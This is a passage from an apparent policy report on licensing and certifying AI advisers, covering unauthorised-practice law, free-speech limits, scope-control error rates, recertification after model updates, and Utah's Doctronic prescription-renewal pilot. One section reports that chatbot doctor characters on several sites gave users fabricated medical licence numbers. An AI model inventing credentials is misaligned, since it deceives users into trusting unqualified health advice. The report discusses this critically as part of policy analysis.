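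If licensing laws don't apply to chatbots, a legislature that wanted to license AI advisers would have to write new law, and developers wouldn't need a certificate to avoid violating the existing ones. If the laws do apply, much of what popular chatbots now do would be illegal in many states, and the schemes to exempt certified legal tools would become more attractive to developers.

Unauthorised practice law is a clumsy way to protect users, though. The plaintiff in this case is the user's opponent, which wants compensation for having to answer her. The lawsuit would not compensate the user, Dela Torre, who lost her lawyers and her motion. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about product liability, because the harm came from a design that lets the chatbot go from giving information to giving advice. Product liability could help injured users more directly,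 since they can sue over a defective product whether or not its maker needed a licence.

### Banned therapists and false doctors

States have moved faster on therapy. Under the seven bans that Ruder lists, AI systems cannot qualify by passing an examination. In Illinois, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative and supporting work. The act doesn't cover religious counselling, peer support or self-help material that makes no claim to be therapy.

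Those exceptions are sensible, but they leave it unclear how the ban applies to general chatbots. If the homeowner tells her chatbot that she can't sleep for worrying about the house, a kind reply is not obviously therapy. Ten such conversations, with suggestions for changing how she thinks about her debts, look much more like therapy. A ban also treats safe and unsafe systems alike. This may be reasonable while nobody knows how to tell them apart, but it gives developers no reason to work out how.

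A bill in New York would apply the same idea to many professions at once. Capitol Fax's *Illinois court case against ChatGPT highlights problems with AI* (2026) quotes the bill's stated purpose, which is to stop chatbots from giving substantive advice that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. Legislators would not have to draw new boundaries between domains, because the bill uses the existing ones, but it would also keep the gaps in them. For example, the chatbot could probably keep discussing the homeowner's taxes, which almost anyone may do, but would have to stop when she asked which court paper to file.

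In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, over characters that claimed to be licensed doctors. A state task force had been looking for such chatbots since February. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that journalists then tested five similar sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI). They chose or created doctor characters, described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on all five sites gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked.

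Companies can reasonably argue that users know the characters are fictional, especially when a user has asked for a doctor. That argument doesn't extend to giving a licence number, whose only purpose is to make someone believe the speaker is qualified. The law against false claims of licensure would matter even under a voluntary scheme, because a certificate is useful only if uncertified systems can't claim to have one, and a model that invents a medical licence number could just as easily invent a certificate. A certifier would therefore need to publish a list that users could check and test how systems respond when asked about their qualifications.

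### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution is an obstacle to licensing AI advisers that does not exist in the same form in other countries. It limits the government's power to restrict speech, and advice consists of words. If a state forbids someone without a licence to tell a neighbour how to answer a foreclosure notice, it is arguably requiring a licence to speak.

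States have usually argued that they regulate professional conduct and affect speech only incidentally. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (31 March 2026) made that argument harder to rely on. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who works only by talking, challenged a Colorado law that banned "conversion therapy" for minors, meaning treatment intended to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court ruled for her 8 to 1. Justice Gorsuch wrote that Colorado "regulates speech as speech" (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban*).

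The Court sent the case back to the lower courts instead of striking the law down itself. It told them to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive that test, and SCOTUSblog reports that the Court strongly hinted this one would not.

The decision's reach is unclear because Colorado's law favoured one viewpoint, letting a counsellor help a client accept an identity but not change it. Justice Kagan, who agreed with the result, suggested that a law which restricted a subject without taking sides might not face strict scrutiny, according to CAFE's *Case Brief SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban Chiles v Salazar*. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought that the law regulated medical care and that Chiles was "not speaking in the ether". Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* echoes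 her concern that the decision treats health professionals' words as the expression of a viewpoint rather than as part of treatment.

A ban on unauthorised legal practice does not take sides on what advice is given. It forbids a non-lawyer to advise a homeowner either to fight a foreclosure or to give up the house. Bans on AI therapy are also neutral in this sense, because they depend on who or what is giving the therapy. Both kinds of law therefore have a better chance of surviving in court than Colorado's, although states can no longer assume that courts will treat talking to a client as conduct rather than speech.

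A case about free legal advice suggests what might happen. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train people who are not lawyers to help New Yorkers respond to debt-collection lawsuits. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that New York's ban on unlicensed legal advice restricted their speech but did not depend on its content, so the state had to pass only a less demanding test. The decision came before *Chiles*, and other courts may now rule differently.

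It is also uncertain whose speech a chatbot's answer is. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech at all. A developer could argue that the answers express its own choices about how to train the model, or that users have a right to receive information. The first argument would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim in Chicago that ChatGPT is a mere tool, but the second would not, since people have a right to read books, which are also tools.

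These doubts affect licensure much more than certification in the strict sense. If chatbot output is speech, then on almost any view a state restricts speech when it forbids unlicensed systems to answer legal questions. Voluntary certification avoids this problem, and a state could still punish false claims of certification, because the Constitution gives little protection to commercial fraud.

Even a neutral licensing law could face a free-speech challenge over its examination. A question about whether ibuprofen interferes with blood-pressure tablets is unlikely to prompt one. But an examiner who failed a model for its advice on a treatment that professionals and politicians dispute might be penalising a viewpoint, and after *Chiles* the developer would have a reason to sue. The examiner could leave out questions about disputed treatments, but the examination would then not test the advice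 for which patients may most need a reliable source.

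## Fitting a domain certificate to a general-purpose model

A certificate under device law covers a product for one purpose, and a professional licence stays with one person across jobs. A general-purpose model fits neither pattern well. Many companies can build products on it at once, its answers change with each product's instructions, and its developer may replace it within months. An authority that wants to certify it for foreclosure law has to decide what to certify and how to limit it to that field.

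### What would hold the certificate

The certificate could apply to the base model, the deployed system, or the system as one institution uses it. The law on who is responsible for harm in each case is unsettled, so the last column of this table shows who would most naturally be responsible.

| Holder | What a test result would cover | What change would void it | Who would answer for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
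| Base model | What the model can do under the examiner's instructions | Further training by the developer | The developer, although it doesn't control how others use the model |
| Deployed system | The answers that users of one product get | A new model, or new instructions, data sources, tools or safeguards | The company that offers the product |
| System in one institution | The answers that one clinic's or legal aid office's clients get, including its staff's checks | Any of the above, or a different mix of clients, or fewer staff to review cases | The institution, perhaps with a claim against its supplier |

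Testing the base model would take the least work, because one round of tests would cover every product built on it. But the wording of the instructions can greatly change a model's score, as the Polish examinations showed, so a base model has no single score to certify. The examiner could fix the instructions and data sources in advance, but would then be testing a particular setup that nobody uses.

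Bergman made a similar point when Penn LDI asked him about the US government's new review of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. He said the review applies to the model, while "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". The same model might draft a reply for a nurse to check or answer a patient alone at night, and a wrong dose is far more dangerous in the second case.

That reasoning favours certifying each institution's use separately, as Bergman would for clinics. But if 20 products each served 500 clinics, an authority would have to test 10,000 combinations of system and clinic instead of 20 systems. Many of the people who most need protection also don't use AI through an institution. The homeowner asks her questions on her phone, so no clinic or legal aid office could hold the certificate, check the answers or take responsibility for them.

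The deployed system therefore looks like the best holder of a certificate for the advice people seek at home. Tests of the base model could still screen out weak candidates early, and hospitals could add local checks. Pasfield expects that one product could hold several certificates, for instance as a mental health coach and a dietary coach. A general chatbot could in principle do the same, although its maker would still need a rule for questions in domains its certificates don't cover.

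### When the best legal answer depends on tax or health

Suppose the homeowner uses a system certified only for law. Her lender offers to let her sell the house for less than she owes and to forgive the remaining $60,000. She asks whether to accept or keep fighting in court. She also mentions that she has fainted twice since starting her new tablets, and asks how to postpone next week's hearing.

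The offer may be attractive under foreclosure law alone, but she will owe $13,200 in tax if the forgiven sum counts as income and is taxed at 22%. She may owe less, or nothing, if her debts were larger than the value of everything she owned. The best legal move therefore depends on her tax bill, which depends on facts that a foreclosure adviser might never ask for.

Under a strict rule of refusal, the system would explain the offer and how to postpone a hearing, and decline to discuss anything else. This is the easiest rule to enforce, because a certifier only has to count the off-topic answers. But even if the legal help were flawless, she could sign the agreement and not learn about the $13,200 until the following spring. Ignoring the fainting would be worse, since even a stranger would tell her to call a doctor.

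Under a rule of referral, the system would tell her to ask a tax adviser about the forgiven debt before she signs, and to contact her doctor about the fainting straight away. A careful lawyer would do much the same. Most of the burden would fall on her, because she is already behind on her mortgage and may not find an affordable tax adviser before the offer expires. The system can also refer only the problems it detects. If it detected the tax problem 80% of the time, and half of the people it referred then got advice, only 40% of people with the problem would get the advice they needed. A certificate in foreclosure law would have to cover enough tax law for the system to recognise such a question, though not enough for it to answer.

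The system could instead pass the question to another system certified for tax, so she wouldn't have to find one herself. But if the transfer, the tax answer and the legal answer were each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, all three would be right in about 86% of cases. One system might also recommend the offer on legal grounds while the other recommends against it because of the tax. Neither certificate would cover choosing between those recommendations, which is the advice she wanted.

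The remaining rule is to answer the tax question and warn her that the certificate covers only law. She would get an estimate in time to use it. However, nobody would have examined the tax advice, and a product that displays a certificate may seem trustworthy on every subject. A warning may not correct that impression, since many of the young investors in the FCA's survey already thought regulation covered AI-generated financial information.

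How much a refusal protects the homeowner depends on what she does next. If she takes the tax question to an uncertified chatbot that runs on the same model, she gets much the same answer based on less information about her legal situation, and the refusal will have protected the certifier's reputation more than it protected her.

The right rule seems to depend on the question. Certified advisers in every domain should have to tell someone with alarming symptoms to get medical help. For the tax question, it seems best for the adviser to refer her by default, and to give a provisional answer with a warning if her deadline leaves no time for a referral to work. A certifier could enforce this by including mixed cases in the legal examination and marking a missed referral as a legal error.

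### Keeping a system within its domain

All of these rules require the system to recognise when a question leaves its domain. The simplest method is to write the limits into its instructions. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works by instructing models to act as 21 narrow assistants, such as one for bank customers and one for scheduling medical appointments. They asked each assistant suitable questions, unrelated quiz questions, and the same quiz questions reworded to look suitable. These are some of the error rates in English:

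| Model | Suitable questions refused | Unrelated questions answered | Disguised unrelated questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The strongest of them still followed their instructions fairly well when a question was plainly off-topic. The homeowner's tax question is harder to recognize as out of scope than a quiz question, because it arises naturally in a conversation about foreclosure. The results for disguised questions may be a better guide to how models would handle it, although those questions are artificial too, since another AI model reworded them to hide that they were off-topic.

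Answering one disguised question can also make a model less likely to refuse later questions outside its domain. When Llama 3.3 was acting as a personnel assistant, it refused 99.6% of plainly unrelated questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered a disguised one. Gemma 3 27B kept refusing plainly unrelated questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 74.2% to 23.3%. A certifier who tested each question in a fresh conversation would miss this effect.

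A fix that works for one model can make another refuse suitable questions. Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the instructions after each user's message. Llama 3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of suitable ones. The same reminder made the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of suitable questions, up from 3%.

Developers can also train the model to stay within the limits. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) compares several methods and finds that ordinary fine-tuning on examples works best when the developer has a wide variety of irrelevant questions to train on. For an adviser, that variety is hard to collect because users can bring up anything.

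A separate classifier could sort each question before the adviser sees it, as Bonardi and Branting's scheme requires. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, had 22 models label questions as law, finance, healthcare or none of these. The best overall, Gemma 3 27B, assigned 94.7% of the questions from the three domains to the right domain and rejected 97.4% of the others. If each legal question had the same 94.7% chance of being sorted correctly, independently of the others, the model would sort every message in a ten-message legal conversation correctly only about 58% of the time.

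Several smaller models looked safe because they rejected almost everything. Llama 3.2 3B rejected nearly 100% of unsuitable questions but sorted only 18% of the suitable ones correctly. Šléher and colleagues added examples to the instructions for another model, Granite 4 Tiny, which raised the share of suitable questions it sorted correctly from 37% to 95% but lowered the share of unsuitable questions it rejected from nearly 100% to 67%. For someone with a court deadline, a wrongful refusal can be as harmful as a bad answer, so a certifier would need to set limits on both kinds of error.

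The test questions were easier to sort than many real ones. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced the test, took the questions for the three domains from existing collections, including a legal question-and-answer site and a set of patients' questions to doctors. Most of the question sets that a classifier should reject contain abuse or hate speech, which hardly resembles a request for advice. Every question also has exactly one correct label, so the test can't show how a classifier would handle the homeowner's question about the forgiven debt, which belongs to both law and tax.

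A company with several certified systems could use the labels to route each question to the right one. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) describes a router that chose the right specialist for 98.3% of 60 handwritten questions containing clear clues, such as a diagnosis in a medical question. On 100 requests without such clues, it chose the specialist 1% of the time. People in trouble often leave out these clues. "They want me to sign by Friday, should I?" could concern a mortgage, a settlement or consent to an operation.

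Questions from an unexpected domain cause a further problem. *Qwen Goes Brrr* (2026) describes a system that answered questions about Ukrainian documents by first sorting each question into a domain and then searching only that domain's documents. It placed first in a competition's public round, which had two domains. The final round added a third, the sorter sent some questions to the wrong documents, and the system fell to fifth. A sorter for advice would need a way to decline questions. The finished answer would probably need a second check too, because a purely legal question can still draw a reply full of tax advice.

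The measured error rates suggest that a developer can keep a system away from distant subjects, but there is much less evidence about neighbouring ones, where the boundary between domains matters most. The medical evidence described earlier is discouraging, because two older models gave device-like advice even when researchers told them not to.

### What counts as the same candidate

Bressman and colleagues propose retesting licensed models every year. According to its announcements, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between. A product that passed its test with Fable 5 in June 2026 would next be tested in June 2027. If its maker adopted every new version, and Anthropic kept releasing them at the same pace, the product would go through nearly five updates by then.

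A good test would be difficult to repeat after every update. Bean and colleagues took almost eight weeks to collect the data for their trial with ordinary users. If testing took that long and the model were updated every eleven weeks, the newest version would be certified for only about three weeks before the next update. If the company kept selling the previously certified version during testing, its customers would be using an older model than people with an ordinary chatbot, and they could be less safe if the new model gives better advice.

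The authority could skip tests after minor updates, but it would have to define "minor". The European Union's guidelines on general-purpose models contain one definition. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a model remains the same model whatever its original developer does to it after the main training run, even if the developer retrains it for a specialised purpose. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new one only if it uses more than a third as much computation as went into the original.

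That rule suits its purpose of settling who must file the paperwork, but it would work badly for certificates. Rewriting a product's instructions requires no training but can change its answers a great deal, as can a new safeguard that makes the system refuse more questions about medicines.

It would be more useful to judge whether two versions are the same by comparing their answers. Suppose a certified system gets 900 of 1,000 hidden questions right. The updated version gets 50 of those 900 wrong but gets 30 right that the old version missed, so its score falls only from 90% to 88%. If the update had made no real difference to accuracy, a split at least this uneven among the 80 changed answers would occur about 3% of the time. The certifier would then have a reason to look at the 50 new mistakes, some of which might concern deadlines. Because AI models can answer the same question differently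 each time, the certifier should first run the old version twice and measure how often its answers differ.

Pasfield recommends that certifiers state in advance which updates trigger recertification, much as a pre-approved change plan does for a medical device. A workable rule might be to rerun the hidden questions automatically after every change, and to repeat the trial with people when the company switches models or the rerun turns up a serious new error. The company would have to report every change, including changes to the instructions it gives the model. It would also need a contract requiring its supplier to give notice before changing the model.

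### Which chatbot people would use

Even if an authority overcomes these problems and certifies a foreclosure assistant, the homeowner will still have a general chatbot on her phone that can also discuss her medication and her tax bill. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether people in her position would choose the certified assistant or the general chatbot, but the available surveys suggest that many would stay with the chatbot.

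Most people who use AI for financial guidance evidently lack great confidence in its expertise, since Kemp's figures show far more users than people with that confidence. If convenience already outweighs their doubts about quality, a certificate may not change which product many of them choose. People who wrongly believe that AI advice is regulated have even less reason to look for a certificate. Those who don't realise that their problem is legal wouldn't know to choose a certified legal product.

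However, most people in the JUSTICE survey who took a legal problem to a chatbot also used other sources of help, so they might add a certified assistant without giving up the general one. Institutions could also direct people to the certified assistant. For example, a court could print the assistant's address on every foreclosure notice, so that homeowners would see it when they needed help.

The effect of certification depends heavily on how many people switch from the general chatbot to the certified assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask about foreclosure, and that the general chatbot gives seriously wrong advice to 6% of its users and the certified assistant to 2%. If everyone uses the general chatbot, 60,000 people get seriously wrong advice. If half of the million switch, the number falls to 40,000, but if only a tenth switch, it falls to 56,000. If the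 certified assistant turns away a quarter of that tenth, and they go back to the general chatbot, the number is 57,000.

A strict boundary can therefore undo some of a certificate's benefit, because every refusal sends someone back to the untested product. A licensing law could prevent this by forbidding uncertified systems to answer, though US courts might strike it down on free-speech grounds. The authority could also try to certify the general chatbot itself, one domain at a time, so that people would not have to switch. But its maker would need a reason to apply, since it can already attract hundreds of millions of users without a certificate.

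### Regulating the general model instead

Displacement is less of a problem if the rules cover every large model, whatever people ask it. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach in its rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally falls under these rules if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, typically takes about that many operations.

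The provider must document how it built the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

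Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

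However, these duties barely address the quality of advice. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. A regulator could argue that bad medical advice to millions of people is also a systemic risk, since the Commission's account of such risks mentions public health. But the Act sets no standard for a correct answer about blood-pressure tablets, let alone foreclosure. It has stricter rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, which would cover many AI medical devices, but Xinhua reports that these won't apply until August 2028.

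A certifier could still use the European rules. They require providers to give companies building on their models information including technical specifications and details of the training and test data. This would help an examiner judge whether a model had seen the questions before, or whether its knowledge of tenancy law came mostly from another country.

The American approach is narrower. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Congress and the states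 could still license AI advisers, but the order does not help them do so.

The public can learn little from this process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House completed the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Secrecy is easier to defend for tests of hacking than for tests of advice, because a certificate for advice is meant to inform the person who relies on the advice.

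Both approaches cover the model behind the homeowner's general chatbot better than most domain schemes do, but under both it could pass without anyone asking it about foreclosure. They also pay least attention to small models, although a model's size is a poor guide to the harm its advice can do. Pasfield quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed a bill based on computing thresholds, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A company could train a small model on old foreclosure cases and sell it to people about to lose their homes. That model might never come near Europe's systemic-risk threshold, and American evaluators testing for hacking ability would have no reason to include it.

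## What the first official authorisations have shown

A few authorities have let AI systems do work that the law reserves to professionals. The best documented case is in Utah, where a system made by Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions since January 2026.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, commits the state's licensing division not to act against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence. Like a licence, the agreement lets one product do what is forbidden to others, but the state expressly does not endorse the product, so it is not vouching for the product's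 competence.

The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a clinician has already prescribed it and it is on a list of about 190 medicines. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

If the homeowner lived in Utah and took lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug on the list, she could pay $4 and ask for a renewal. She would prove her identity and photograph the bottle. The system would compare the label with Surescripts, a network that records the prescriptions pharmacies have filled, and ask about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It would then send the renewal to her pharmacy or pass the case to a doctor, as it should if she mentioned that she had fainted.

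Doctronic did not have to pass an examination. Its main evidence was a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. But the study was weak evidence about renewals, because renewing a drug is a different task from diagnosing a new complaint. Doctors and pharmacists also reviewed the proposal for the state and had some drugs removed from the list of drugs it could renew.

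Most of the assessment was to take place during the trial, with doctors checking less as it went on:

| Phase | Renewals covered | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no minimum score. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of serious error was below about 1.2%.

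The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the next phase, and the office must approve the move. The change is sensible because a good record with allergy tablets is little evidence of how the system will perform with blood thinners. If the groups are the nine classes in the original list, doctors will have to check 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250.

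### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the trial to be suspended immediately. The board argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

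The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the trial already met the normal standard of care, that medical professionals had reviewed the trial before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. The reply gave a fair reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not answer the objection to the later phases, when most patients would get their drugs before any doctor had looked at the request.

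Other doctors objected too. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the programme's five-member oversight board consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

The state's case rests mainly on access to care. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that failure to take medicines as prescribed is linked to about 125,000 US deaths a year. The number of deaths shows that the problem is large, but not how much of it quicker renewals would solve. Some people stop taking a drug because they can't afford it, and others because they dislike its effects.

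Much of the argument is about medical records. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether her kidneys have got worse since her last visit. In May, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or arrange a free video visit first. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic would suggest these steps and record why patients declined. It argued that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the trial was meant to help, and that most states already let pharmacists give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. The office conceded that the comparison with emergency refills was imperfect, since records matter most in managing chronic disease, and Doctronic's patients need that kind of care.

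The office also argued that the list of medicines already left out drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. In the same memorandum, the office proposed requiring a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, another drug on the list. It also proposed extra questions and regular doctor's visits for patients on certain blood thinners, and removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The state has removed flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital.

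Responsibility for a bad renewal is also unsettled. A licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription, which the office presents as a guarantee that somebody is accountable. But under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the system decided, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. The office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater, and proposed that neither provision apply to renewals. In late August, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* still described terms that capped damages and required arbitration, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

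### What the figures show

The state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives them as percentages, which work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 cases:

| The system's decision | Doctors' opinion | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew (720) | First doctor wanted more information, but second doctor approved | 43 |
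| Renew (720) | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor (280) | Appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor (280) | Too cautious | 87 |

Doctronic's headline figure of 97% agreement counts a renewal as correct if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The first doctor's agreement rate, 91%, is a more straightforward measure. If each doctor had questioned 9% of renewals at random, the combined rate would have been about 99%. In fact, the second doctor upheld about a third of the first one's doubts, far more than the 9% expected by chance, so many of those doubts probably had merit.

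Both figures may be too favourable. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the system had collected. If neither the system nor the doctor could see a patient's worrying blood test, the two would agree and both be wrong. The researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* made a related point about relying on rules to pass difficult cases to a doctor: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

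The system's caution is more encouraging. It passed 28% of its cases to a doctor instead of deciding them all itself, although doctors thought nearly a third of those referrals unnecessary. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more. If it does, the earlier agreement rate will no longer apply, and doctors will need to check the system again.

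Nonalgorithmic reports that, according to later data journalists obtained from the state, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the earlier results. The two percentages may have different denominators, since some people presumably failed the identity check, asked for an unlisted drug or gave up. If only renewals completed by the AI count towards the 250 in each group, no more than two groups could have reached that number by September.

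The state has begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. They flagged 13 renewals over safety, and in each case both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. That is a little over 2% if they reviewed all of the nearly 600 renewals, and more if they reviewed only a sample. A flag does not mean that a patient was harmed. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and after about three months the state had heard of no serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But even if every serious harm had come to light, 600 renewals without one would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.5%. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit at that stage.

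The agreement's first year ended in October 2026. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available, so the state has probably extended the agreement. The medical board does not appear to have withdrawn its call for suspension, but it now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

### From refills to diagnosis

Utah has since authorised other systems. Legion Health's system may refill certain psychiatric drugs for stable patients, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports trials in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Outside evaluators approved by the state must now also vet new proposals.

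The acne trial goes further than Doctronic's because the AI makes the diagnosis. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients and prescribe* (2026), patients scan their faces with Nolla Health's app, which scores the acne and chooses among eight skin treatments. Doctors check the first 100 prescriptions in advance and those of the next 400 patients afterwards, then at least 10% each month. Even if doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of such errors could still be 3%. That may be tolerable here, since Nolla's chief executive says the drugs' side effects are limited to irritation and dryness, but it would be a poor precedent for stronger drugs.

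On 24 November the office published a draft law that would make some of these arrangements permanent. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's definition of "meaningful review", which requires a licensed clinician to judge each output before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. By that definition, the second and third phases of Doctronic's trial involve no meaningful review. Systems without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, and whoever controlled them could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider. The draft does not settle whether federal device law also covers these systems.

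### Law firms that use AI

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield AI in 2025 as the first law firm to deliver its services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. It drafts the reminder, the formal letter before a claim and the court papers, and guides the client through the small claims process up to the trial.

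The SRA examined how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented facts. The system may not suggest case law, which language models have often made up, and it needs the client's approval for each step. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry the same insurance as any other. Garfield's co-founder, the solicitor Philip Young, planned to check every document at first and a sample later, much as in Utah.

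This gives clients better protection than an unregulated chatbot, whatever the quality of the software. But the SRA judged the firm's procedures rather than the system's test score, and there seem to be no public figures on how often Garfield's papers contain mistakes or how often its clients recover their money. The task is also easier than the homeowner's, because a business chasing an unpaid invoice usually knows what it wants and has the documents, whereas she may not know she has a defence.

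Two American states have opened legal services more widely. Since 2020 the Utah Supreme Court has run a separate sandbox for legal services, which has admitted businesses owned by non-lawyers and some that deliver help through software. Its regulators look for three kinds of harm: a client gets a bad legal result, fails to use a right she has, or buys a service she doesn't need. Providers report regularly on their services and complaints. These harms are sensible to monitor, and the second would cover the homeowner's missed defence, but a complaint would reveal it only if she found out that the defence existed.

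Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021, as long as each firm has a lawyer responsible for compliance. AI companies can use this route, and in 2025 the state licensed Eudia Counsel, which combines lawyers with AI to serve large companies. Such a licence can cover any legal work the firm takes on, but it belongs to the firm and does not certify that its software is competent.

### Trials in finance

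Financial regulators also authorise firms more often than software. In the United States, an automated investment adviser usually registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires it to make disclosures and act in clients' interests but does not examine the program's advice. In Britain, the FCA reviewed ten automated investment services in 2018, all run by firms already subject to its rules. It found that many had not properly assessed customers' knowledge, aims or ability to bear losses. Authorising the firms had not been enough to ensure suitable advice, even though the services mostly used fixed questionnaires, which are much easier to inspect than a language model.

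The FCA has since started a programme that supports firms as they try out AI in live markets. Brogle and colleagues (2025) came closer to certification in the strict sense with a pilot in the financial industry. Their certificate was specific to the context where an AI system is used, which is narrower than finance as a whole and similar to the single clinical setting in Bergman's scheme.

### What the authorities actually approved

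| Case | What the authority allowed | What it assessed beforehand | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewing existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines | The proposal, the list of drugs and a company study of a different task | Doctors: every case, then a sample |
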